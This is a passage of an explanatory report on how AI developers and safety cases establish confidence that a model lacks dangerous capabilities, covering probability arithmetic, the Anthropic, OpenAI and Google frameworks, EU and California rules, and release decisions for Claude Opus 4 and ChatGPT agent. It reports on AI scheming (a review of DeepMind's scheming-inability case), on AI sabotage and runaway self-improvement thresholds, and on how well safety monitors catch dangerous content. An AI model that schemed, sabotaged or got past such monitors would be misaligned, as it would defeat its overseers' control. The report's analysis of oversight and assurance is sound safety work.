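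Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a safety case from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues. The case is that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it lacks the necessary abilities. Developers can test for known kinds of attack but not for kinds nobody has thought of, so for those the template relies on monitoring after release. Barrett and colleagues examined the claim that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline: one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch off the model. These three subclaims, together with four side-claims, make seven components.

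The product method multiplies the seven probabilities. The sum-of-doubts method subtracts each probability from 1 to get a doubt, adds up the doubts, and subtracts the total from 1. With made-up probabilities, including 60% for the evidence on detection, the product method gave the seven-day claim a confidence of about 20%. The sum-of-doubts method gave zero because the doubts added up to more than 1.

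Barrett and colleagues then calculated what the components would need for 95% overall, assuming that all seven had the same probability p. For the product,

p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 99.270%.

For the sum of doubts,

7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, so p = 99.286%.

They think such high confidence would be extremely difficult to achieve for any of the seven components, and the fragment is only a small part of a full safety case. A developer that needed 99.9% confidence overall would need about 99.986% confidence in each component.

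The product is exact if the components are independent, meaning that learning whether some of them are true would not change the probability of the others. The sum of doubts doesn't need this assumption. The probability that at least one component is false can never be more than the sum of the doubts, and it equals the sum only when no two components can be false together. (Barrett and colleagues write that independence makes the sum exact, which is a mistake.)

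If confidence in each of seven components is 99.27%, adding up the seven doubts of 0.73% shows that overall confidence is at least 94.89%. If the components are independent, it is 95%, only about a tenth of a percentage point higher. If they could only fail together, perhaps because one overworked team handled them all, it would be 99.27%. Small independent doubts therefore lower overall confidence almost as much as they possibly could. Barrett and colleagues point out that detection, revision and removal may share staff and a budget, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent could be too pessimistic.

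Imprecision also accumulates. If the evidence supports only a range from 99.0% to 99.6% for each component, the product ranges from 93.2% to 97.2%. Barrett and colleagues suggest obtaining the component probabilities from a panel of language models, using a version of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds. They value this approach because others could reproduce the results. But reproducible estimates can still be wrong by more than 0.7 percentage points, the most doubt allowed for each component.

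### Other ways to build the argument

Under both methods, the calculated confidence falls when someone notices a hidden assumption and adds it as a side-claim, even though this improves the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby had suggested correcting for the drop by hand, which Barrett and colleagues consider subjective.

Barrett and colleagues suggest changing the argument instead. A developer could support one claim with several kinds of evidence that rely on different mechanisms, or include a probability in the claim itself. For example, it could claim that the chance of cyber damage above a stated sum is below a stated limit, rather than that there is no cyber risk. The developer would probably be more confident of the weaker claim, but this only helps if the limit is low enough for the decision.

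In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend multiplying the subclaims' probabilities or adding up their doubts for general use, because both methods give very low probabilities for the main claim and largely ignore the argument's structure. They now choose a formula based on how the subclaims support the main claim. Their example has three subclaims with probabilities of 90%, 85% and 80%.

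| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, with no assumption about how they are linked | Sum of doubts | 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Product | 61.2% |
| Each builds on the ones before it | Product of conditional probabilities (90%, 89% and 95%) | 76.1% |
| They cover separate circumstances of equal weight | Average | 85% |
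| They support the same claim with completely overlapping evidence | Highest of the three | 90% |
| They support the same claim with independent evidence | One minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

The choice of formula matters far more here than a few percentage points in any subclaim. A developer that wants a high figure therefore has a reason to describe its evidence as independent. In another example from Bloomfield and Rushby, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and analyzing the code without running it gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by a 90% confidence that the methods are diverse enough, and get about 89.5%. That seems too low if the only worry is that the methods overlap, because testing alone gave 95%. Using 95% for the case where they overlap completely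 gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a weighted average for arguments divided by hazard. This works if the parts are alternative situations and only one will arise. It would be a serious mistake to use it for the claim that a model has none of several dangerous capabilities, since the model could have more than one, and any one makes the claim false. If each hazard is ruled out at 99.9%, the average is 99.9% whether there are twenty hazards or two thousand, but the credence that all of them are absent is much lower for two thousand.

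The new approach doesn't raise confidence in the seven-day claim either. A developer can't revise its safety case in response to an attack it hasn't detected, so each step depends on the ones before. Bloomfield and Rushby read the estimates for detection, revision and removal as already assuming that the earlier steps succeed. Multiplying 48%, 81% and 56% therefore gives about 21.8%, the same result as the product method, without having to assume independence.

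### Doubts about the numbers themselves

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue in *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0* that confidence cannot be reduced to a single number. They want a safety case to be logically sound and to survive determined criticism before anyone calculates a probability. Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby would use such probabilities mainly for less critical systems. That would exclude most of the hazards for which a developer needs 99.9% confidence.

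The 2025 report gives historical examples for and against using numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, and a percentage might have prevented the confusion. Managers relied on numerical risk estimates before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, even though engineers had serious concerns about how the rubber seals would perform in the cold.

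*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how reviewers used Assurance 2.0 to examine Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend). Two of the reviewers weighed the evidence numerically. They found that this made them examine it more carefully, but that the outputs were "not directly useful".

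Rough numbers can still show that an argument is not good enough. If seven independent components must all hold and nobody can defend more than 99% confidence in any of them, the overall confidence is at most about 93%, and the developer doesn't need a better estimate to know that it has missed a 99.9% threshold. It is much less safe to conclude from a calculated 99.95% that an argument is good enough, because one overconfident estimate or the wrong formula could have produced that figure.

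### Fifty releases

The same arithmetic applies to a series of releases. If a developer rules out C in fifty models, with a credence of exactly 99.9% each time and independent errors, the probability that at least one of them has C is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9%.

The next table extends this to other numbers of verdicts. Ten hazards in each of fifty releases would require 500.

| Independent verdicts | Chance of at least one error at 99.9% each | Credence needed in each for 95% overall | Credence needed in each for 99.9% overall |
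|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 7 | 0.7% | 99.27% | 99.986% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 99.90% | 99.998% |
| 500 | 39.4% | 99.99% | 99.9998% |

The second column is a worst case for a developer that keeps to its threshold, because many of the developer's verdicts would be more than 99.9% certain. A 4.9% chance of an error is not by itself a reason to raise the threshold. If each release has its own safeguards and the losses add up, the loss ratio already accounts for the losses from those errors.

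Errors are unlikely to be independent when successive models go through the same tests, because tests that cannot detect C in one model may also fail to detect it in the next. Suppose that, after fifty sets of clean results, there is a 1% chance that the tests cannot detect C. If they cannot, each model independently has a 10% chance of having C. If they can, none of the models has it. The probability of C in any one model is still 0.1%, but if one model has C, each of the others now has a 10% chance of having it too.

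| What the fifty releases share | Chance of at least one error | Average number of errors if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.9% | 1 |
| The tests | 1.0% | 5 |
| The tests, and whether they have C | 0.1% | 50 |

The last row describes models so similar that either all of them have C or none does. The expected number of errors is 0.05 in every row. Sharing tests makes the developer more likely to avoid mistakes entirely, but any mistake will probably affect several models. That is worse if several simultaneous attacks would do more than several times the damage of one.

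If one released model turns out to have C, the developer learns that its tests cannot detect C. The probability of C in each of the other 49 models then rises from 0.1% to 10%, assuming that the models share only the tests. All of them need safeguards again. The developer can restore safeguards for models that it runs on its own servers, but not for models whose weights it has published.

A year without a successful attack would do little to reassure the developer. If each model with C has a 1% chance of being used in such an attack within twelve months, as assumed earlier, five of these models would probably lead to no successful attacks in that time.

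Some releases rely on the same test result as well as the same testing method. According to the review of Google DeepMind's safety case, if a model stays below the company's alert threshold for a capability, the company assumes that models it builds before the next regular round of testing haven't reached the capability threshold either. The reviewers object that some of the abilities behind scheming, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, also make it more useful, so the developer is working to increase them. Later models are therefore more likely to have the capability than the tested model. If the remaining probability is 0.1% for the tested model and doubles with each new model, it reaches 1.6% by the fourth new model.

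### Dividing an allowance of doubt

A developer can control the total by setting the largest acceptable probability of at least one error and giving each hazard a share. Like the sum of doubts, this works whether or not the errors are independent. If the total is 0.1% and there are five hazards, equal shares are 0.02%, so the developer would need a credence of 99.98% that each hazard is absent.

A fixed total also prevents a developer from making a hazard look negligible by dividing it, as when the testers in the earlier example split C into twenty ways of guiding an attack. The parts together use up as much of the total as the undivided hazard would, however many there are.

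Equal shares make sense only for hazards of similar severity. A 0.02% chance that a model can help start a pandemic is much worse than a 0.02% chance that it can write convincing scam emails. A better allowance would limit the total expected loss. The developer could then accept a higher probability for a milder hazard, or for one that is especially expensive to test, as long as it reduced the expected loss from other hazards to compensate. This requires everyone to agree on how severe each hazard is relative to the others, and a developer could exploit it by understating the severity of whichever hazard it had failed to rule out.

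Goemans and colleagues leave the overall judgement outside their cyber template. A full safety case, they say, would also need to claim that its list of risks is complete and that individually acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. They expect developers to rely on outside assessments for this, including from government authorities. That seems right for the total risk, because people outside the company would suffer most of the harm and no single company can see the total across all companies. If twenty companies each allowed a 0.1% chance of error a year, the chance of at least one error could be as high as 2% a year.

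The developer is better placed to divide its allowance among hazards because it knows where more testing would help most. But an outside body would have to approve the division before testing began. Otherwise, the developer could wait for the results and then assign the largest share to the hazard with the most remaining doubt.

The allowance should apply to a period rather than to each release. Otherwise a developer could split one large update into ten small ones and get ten allowances, or call ten different models a single release to avoid testing them separately. A model would stop counting towards the total once the developer withdrew it or restored its safeguards.

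A total covers only the hazards on the list. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case found that the company's framework tests for misuse, the automation of AI research and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims the developer did not intend. It does not cover combinations of these, such as a person misusing a misaligned model, or harm caused by simple mistakes. A developer that divides its whole allowance among the listed hazards in effect gives the others a probability of zero, so it should reserve some of the allowance for them. Nobody can calculate the right size for that reserve, but the number of hazards that outside reviewers add to the list would give some indication.

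## What safety frameworks and laws require before a capability counts as absent

The leading companies' safety frameworks do not require a developer to calculate an acceptance threshold or divide up its allowance of doubt. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all list capability thresholds and describe how they look for them, but none specifies how confident it must be before treating a threshold as not reached. Their rules differ mainly in who has to prove what and in what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

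### Anthropic's affirmative case and its replacement

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, matched capability levels with safeguards. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company dropped its prespecified tests for models that seemed to be below a threshold and instead required "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds". Tests chosen in advance might miss new risks, or might be stricter than the real threshold of concern. Anthropic's best tests also changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

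An affirmative case puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the capability is absent. If the evidence is inconclusive, nobody can make the case, and the capability is not ruled out. This works like the rule that the lower end of the credence range must clear the threshold, except that Anthropic never said how far "sufficiently far" was or how sure the company had to be of it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels", but it did not specify those levels.

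Anthropic rewrote the policy in Version 3, of February 2026. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it discusses whether it believes it has crossed each threshold. The policy sets no standard of evidence for concluding that a threshold hasn't been crossed. Once one has been crossed, the policy calls for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. For the lower of the two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, this argument must show that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The call for a strong argument is one of the policy's recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own.

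Most thresholds now count as crossed when Anthropic concludes that they have been, whereas the 2024 rule required Anthropic to show that a model was far from the threshold.

One threshold in Anthropic's policy differs from the others because it applies as soon as it is "plausible" that AI systems could carry out sabotage leading to much higher odds of a global catastrophe. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. If "plausible" meant a credence of 5%, Anthropic would need 95% confidence that the systems couldn't do this before it could say that the threshold didn't apply. The policy gives no such figure, but it does put the burden of proof back on those who claim the capability is absent. Anthropic expects that the argument for safety may at first rest largely on what the models can't do, and that it will need monitoring and other evidence as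 the risk becomes harder to rule out.

The threshold for automated research and development is the most detailed. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if compute and algorithms together normally give a ninefold gain in a year, the doubled rate would give about an 81-fold gain.

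Anthropic changed this definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. For example, if progress would have fallen to threefold a year but AI research tools keep it at ninefold, the threshold is not met, even though the pace is double what it would have been (ninefold is two successive threefold gains). Anthropic explains that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress gives less reason to expect it. That may well be right, and the company admits that the threshold has been hard to define. But changing the definition can make a claim of absence true without any new test, as can choosing a loss ratio after seeing the results. A developer could guard against this by also reporting, for one round, what it would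 have concluded under the old definition.

### What happens when nobody can tell

Anthropic's original default was to pause. The appendix to its current policy replaces this with commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the automated research threshold), and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can also make strong arguments that the risk is contained, it will match their overall level of protection, delaying if necessary to do so.

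Both commitments require strong evidence about Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, and would then use its judgement. Doubt about a model used to lead to a pause, but now no commitment to pause applies if Anthropic is unsure about its competitors, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints complaints from the critic Nathan Calvin, who describes version 3 as abandoning "unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company can't give enough assurance about risk.

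Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections may set the pace. This implies that the loss ratio L is smaller than it looks, because a pause does more damage if it also ends the careful developer's safety research, and prevents less harm if someone else releases a similar model anyway. This is a relevant kind of argument, but any company could make it. Anthropic partly guards against its misuse by requiring its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company, to approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with other developers. It also promises to acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms.

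Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). It treats a model "for which risk assessment indicates no CCL is reached" as posing an acceptable level of severe risk. This wording can be read in two ways, and the difference could affect whether a model is released. It could require evidence that the capability is absent, in which case an inconclusive assessment isn't enough. It could also require only that the assessment gave no sign of the capability, in which case an inconclusive assessment is enough.

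OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) in April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework by August 2026. In November 2026, OpenAI described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model goes through research, internal deployment and external deployment, and it needs a safety review to advance to the next stage. If the review is undecided, the model stays at its current stage, which is the appropriate default when the loss ratio is high.

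Whatever the tests show, OpenAI also trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. A developer that takes such precautions doesn't have to rule out the capability at that stage, and a test that misses it does less damage. But the precautions add overhead even when the model lacks the capability. Constantin puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of compute, which is one of the few published figures that could be used in the denominator of a loss ratio.

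OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access, but gives no standard for passing the review. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, AI Lab Watch judged the new text clearly better than the old one, but complained that the sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

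### Safety margins

Google sets the alert thresholds on its early-warning tests with a margin for what a test may have missed and for progress before the next assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google analyzes it more closely and prepares a response plan, which may only involve more testing if the critical level is still distant. If faster progress makes the margin too small, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold. Google explains the margin's purpose but doesn't give its size.

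A margin of this kind is a distance in capability, and converting it into a credence takes another step. In an invented example, testers score models on a 100-point scale, C begins at 70, and the alert threshold is 50. Better tools raise a model's score by an average of 10 points in the twelve months after release. The gains are normally distributed around that average, and the table shows how much the credence changes with their spread.

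| Standard deviation of later gains | Chance that a model scoring 50 stays below 70 | Margin needed for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 97.7% | 25.5 points |
| 10 points | 84.1% | 40.9 points |
| 15 points | 74.8% | 56.4 points |

A margin of 20 points is far too small in every row. If the evidence permits any spread from 5 to 15 points, a developer that uses the lower end of its credence range needs the largest margin, which means setting its alert threshold at about 14. Even that threshold may be too high, because real gains can be more extreme than a bell curve implies. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows rose by 66 points when the tools improved.

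Anthropic once had a "6× buffer" between its models and a capability threshold. It removed the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough for "confident predictions about the precise buffer". It also dropped a rule that testers should spend 1% of compute on elicitation, and asked them instead to match the effort they expected from potential adversaries and to estimate informally how much further research would raise scores. Matching adversaries' effort is a better target than a fixed percentage, because what matters is whether adversaries could succeed. The reason for dropping the buffer is less convincing, because someone who doesn't know how large a margin to leave should usually leave a larger one, as the last row of the table shows.

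The current policy gives early warning in a different way. Its automated research threshold covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed, so the threshold can be met before any existing model meets it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 2026 company filing that reached this conclusion.

### Who decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the trust then receive it, along with the Risk Report and the internal criticism of that report. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report.

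Outside review is compulsory only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a highly capable model. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, so if it wrongly concludes that no model has crossed the automated research threshold, it also exempts itself from the review that might have found the mistake. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand a review anyway, at its discretion, and Anthropic can seek one voluntarily. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but considered it plausible that models had crossed an early-warning threshold. An outsider asking whether a crossing is plausible can reach a different answer from a company asking whether it has happened, even if both look at the same evidence.

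At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group may review determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Google makes the determination itself and may consult outside experts if it sees fit. Neither company gives the final decision to someone who would suffer from a missed hazard but gain nothing from a release.

### Codes and statutes

Legislators have mostly built on the companies' own frameworks. According to GovAI, such frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

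The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to a rule for when a capability counts as absent. Signatories define measurable tiers of risk, chiefly in terms of capabilities, and apply them with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for weak elicitation, improvements after the assessment and safeguards that fail, which are nearly the same as the reasons several clean test results can all be wrong together. Signatories may go ahead only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. Inconclusive evidence therefore counts against proceeding, which is the right default. But each company sets its own tiers and margin, and the Code doesn't specify a probability.

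California's law requires large developers to publish how they set and assess their thresholds, but it sets no standard for how strong the evidence must be that a model is below one. Companies have responded to such laws with documents separate from their voluntary policies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices relate to the California law and the EU Code, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. A company's legal duties may therefore be narrower than its voluntary policy. Calvin makes this complaint about Anthropic, saying its compliance framework has no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

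| Rule | What lets a company treat a threshold as not reached | If the evidence is undecided | Type of standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | An affirmative case that the model is far enough away | Not ruled out | Lower end of the range, with no figure |
| Anthropic, July 2026, most thresholds | The company's own conclusion | Executives decide | Unquantified judgement |
| Anthropic, July 2026, sabotage by AI systems | The danger is not plausible | Threshold applies | Lower end of the range, with no figure |
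| Google, September 2025 | An assessment that "indicates" no critical level | Unclear | Unquantified judgement, with a margin of unstated size |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | A review that finds the protections sufficient | Model stays at its stage | Unquantified judgement, with a cautious default |
| EU Code of Practice | The company's own criteria, with a safety margin | May not proceed | Lower end of the range, with no figure |

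None of the frameworks or laws in the table sets a threshold calculated from costs. Some companies consider costs later, without numbers. Anthropic explains in its Risk Reports whether the benefits justify the risks, and Google wants its mitigations to balance "safety with innovation".

The invented developer would reach different decisions under these rules. After three clean results, its credence that C was absent ranged from about 99.5% to 99.96%, and 99.5% was too low for it to drop the safeguards. The looser reading of Google's rule would allow it to drop them, because no test gave any sign of C. Under Anthropic's 2024 rule, the decision would depend on whether the people judging the affirmative case thought 99.5% was enough, which they might never have discussed.

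### The charge of unreasonable confidence

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, is the fullest criticism of such rules. It appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, but the views are the writers' own. It reviews five companies' frameworks as they stood in early 2025, including OpenAI's version of December 2023.

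They first criticize companies for writing about measured capability as if it were actual capability, and they insert the missing words into quotations to show this. Google described its approach to models that "pose risks of severe harm through misuse", and they add "we assess to" before "pose". Meta wrote of thresholds that prompt particular measures, and they add that this happens only if test results suggest a model may have reached them. A model with an undetected capability gets no safeguards under either text. Like Barnett and Thiergart, they hold that tests give a lower bound on capability, and they object that companies treat it as an upper bound.

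They also complain that no framework states how much risk may remain after all precautions, or describes a process for estimating it. They want companies to estimate the chances of failing to anticipate a dangerous capability, failing to detect it, and failing to provide adequate safeguards, and then to estimate the remaining risk. They want a framework to include a procedure for producing these estimates and a cost-based threshold, under which the company stops when the estimated risk exceeds the expected benefits. They don't insist that the framework include the estimates themselves, since a company should keep revising them.

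Collman and colleagues worry most about hazards that nobody tests for. Anthropic's early 2025 policy left very persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company didn't yet understand the capability well enough. The same policy required a compelling case that no unexamined threat carried substantial risk. Collman and colleagues reply that not understanding a danger is no evidence that it is small. Google's later framework covers harmful manipulation, but Anthropic's current table of four thresholds still has no row for it.

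OpenAI's 2025 framework has the same weakness in its rules for which capabilities to consider. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts as relevant to risk only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. The framework also has Research Categories alongside the tracked ones, so a danger that fails a criterion can still receive attention. But requiring a danger to be measurable means that worse measurement leads to fewer safeguards, which is also the flaw in the argument that one may ignore whatever one can't distinguish from zero.

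Parts of the criticism are out of date. Google now refers to what a risk assessment "indicates" and admits that its assessments will often involve "subjective analysis", although it has kept the sentence about models that "pose risks" without adding that qualification. Anthropic now analyses the risk that remains after its safeguards. In a filing reported in UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, it also openly acknowledged false negatives, saying that it didn't always notice a significant acceleration in its own progress at once and might fail to notice one in time. The criticism also never fully applied to alert thresholds or the affirmative case, both of which exist because measurements may understate capability. The complaint about remaining risk still holds, because none of the three companies has said how much it would accept.

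### The case for standards in words

Developers have some legitimate reasons for avoiding numbers. Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a threshold has been passed or which safeguards will be enough, and that specific methods go out of date as research advances. A list of required controls proved too rigid, so Anthropic now asks what kind of argument a developer should be able to make. Google says it relies on judgement because risk assessment is immature.

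A published figure might also mislead. A credence of 99.9% looks like a measurement even when much of it is guesswork, and readers would compare companies' figures even though they rest on different assumptions. A company required to reach 99.9% will tend to do so, and may then trust the figure too much, as managers did before the Challenger accident.

Collman and colleagues answer that sound engineering means putting a number on uncertainty, even if the number is a guess, and that poor understanding should lead to a wide estimate. They suspect that companies avoid numbers because honest ones would frighten investors and policymakers. The objection to false precision applies only to exact figures. A developer that reports a probability of absence between 98.8% and 99.99% doesn't overstate what it knows, and readers can see that the low end falls short of 99.9%.

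Stating probabilities in words hides the same uncertainty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It supports this with four arguments, two concluding that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". If "unlikely" means 10% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, Bloomfield and Rushby's formulas for combining arguments that support one claim give a remaining probability of about 0.09% if the four are independent and 10% if they overlap completely. "Very unlikely" could describe either figure, but the first is just low enough for a loss ratio of 1,000 and the second is about a hundred times too high.

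Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. Two reviewers at such a body who disagree about whether an argument is "strong" may disagree about the evidence, or they may agree about the evidence but disagree about how much risk the public should bear. They would need to know which question they were deciding, and they can't tell from the word "strong" alone.

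## Release decisions when a capability could not be ruled out

Words such as "strong" and "sufficient" are open to interpretation, so the best evidence of developers' standards is what they have done when their tests were inconclusive. Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced several times that they could not rule out a dangerous capability, and added safeguards. In the same period they judged other models or capabilities to be below a threshold, sometimes on results that were not much more reassuring.

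### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, and applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards only to Opus 4. ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the affirmative-case rule then in force, Anthropic also had to apply ASL-3 to any model it had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below that capability threshold.

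Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used only basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The average score was 25% for the control group, 42% for the group with Sonnet 4 (an uplift of 1.70 times) and 63% for the group with Opus 4 (2.53 times). Anthropic estimated that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below the 2.8 limit, but Anthropic considered it "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

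That was a sensible way to treat an estimate from so few people. Anthropic gives each average with a plus-or-minus figure of 11 to 13 points, but doesn't explain in its description of the trial what these figures measure. The table shows rough ranges, which are not Anthropic's own, for the two most likely meanings, assuming nine people in each group.

| Model | Uplift | 95% range if the figures are standard deviations | 95% range if they are 95% margins on the averages |
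|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2.53 | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| Sonnet 4 | 1.70 | 1.2 to 2.5 | 0.9 to 3.0 |

If the figures are standard deviations, requiring the whole range to lie below 2.8 leads to the decisions Anthropic made. If they are margins of error on the averages, neither model meets that requirement.

Other results were also less clear for Sonnet 4 than Anthropic's conclusion suggests. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling the capability out, scores above 80% as ruling it in, and scores in between as requiring further evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, in the middle range on both tasks, and Anthropic commented that it remained below the level for ruling the capability in. On 33 questions about biological weapons, both models beat experts on 17, well below Anthropic's limit of 27. Experts from Deloitte found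 that Sonnet 4 performed much like an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and clearly below Opus 4. Much of the case for Sonnet 4 therefore consisted of comparisons with other models, which show that it was less dangerous than Opus 4 but not how far it was from the threshold.

Anthropic also judged Opus 4 to be "still far" from the ASL-4 threshold, which concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes, including help with designing novel weapons. On automated tests for this, Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7, and expert testers thought it unlikely to help other experts much. Anthropic described its work on this threat as preliminary.

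The ASL-3 safeguards included classifiers, models that monitor requests and answers and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. Anthropic expected the classifiers to need only moderate extra computing power, and vetted customers could get exemptions. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. It said it might remove the protections if further study showed that the model didn't need them.

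Anthropic decided to use these safeguards before it had the results. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company resolved after releasing Sonnet 3.7 to protect its next, most advanced model this way even if it had not yet established a need, partly to get practice before the safeguards became necessary. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, that when the company was unsure whether it could rule out the risk, it wanted to "bias towards caution". Anthropic later wrote that it could "no longer confidently rule out" the capability, wording that implies a threshold below certainty.

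### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. The company treated it as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. Its earlier models had been "on the cusp" of High, and it reasoned that several seemingly minor improvements could together take a model across the threshold.

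This reasoning avoids a mistake similar to dividing a hazard into negligible parts. A developer that only asks whether each new model is much more dangerous than the last may never notice when its models cross the threshold for a dangerous capability, because each increase can be small.

The test results were mixed. The model outscored all its predecessors on questions about laboratory protocols but stayed below the median expert's 42%. It did no better than earlier models on virology questions. The biosecurity group SecureBio gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, and it answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought it could help graduate students considerably, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

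OpenAI also gave people without a biology background two quizzes on producing dangerous biological agents, one with ChatGPT agent and one without. On one subject, they averaged 50.5% with it and 44.7% without it, and on the other, 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. OpenAI tested whether the improvement was greater than 0.6 standard deviations, a large effect, and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. It concluded that ChatGPT agent did not have a large effect on people's answers.

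Failing to find a large effect does not establish that there is none, but an equivalence test with a limit of 0.6 can use the same figures. Subtracting OpenAI's p-values from 1 gives the p-values for this test, 0.05 and 0.01. The data therefore exclude a large effect on one subject and are borderline for the other. But the participants used a pre-release version of the product, and OpenAI counts this as a test of its safeguards, so the result provides little evidence of what the model could do without them.

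The safeguards scanned all of the agent's traffic. On deliberately difficult examples, the system's second-stage monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous content, and about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI accepted the false alarms to catch more dangerous content. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, also told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had no definitive evidence of the dangerous capability but applied safeguards anyway. OpenAI then used almost identical wording to explain its decision for gpt-5-thinking, its next major model.

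### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI took longer to treat a model as High in cybersecurity. In November 2025, it described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, as "very capable" in the field but below High, and expected models to cross the threshold soon. TechInformed reported that the company was planning as if each new model could reach High and building safeguards in advance. OpenAI also judged the next version, GPT-5.2-Codex, to be below High.

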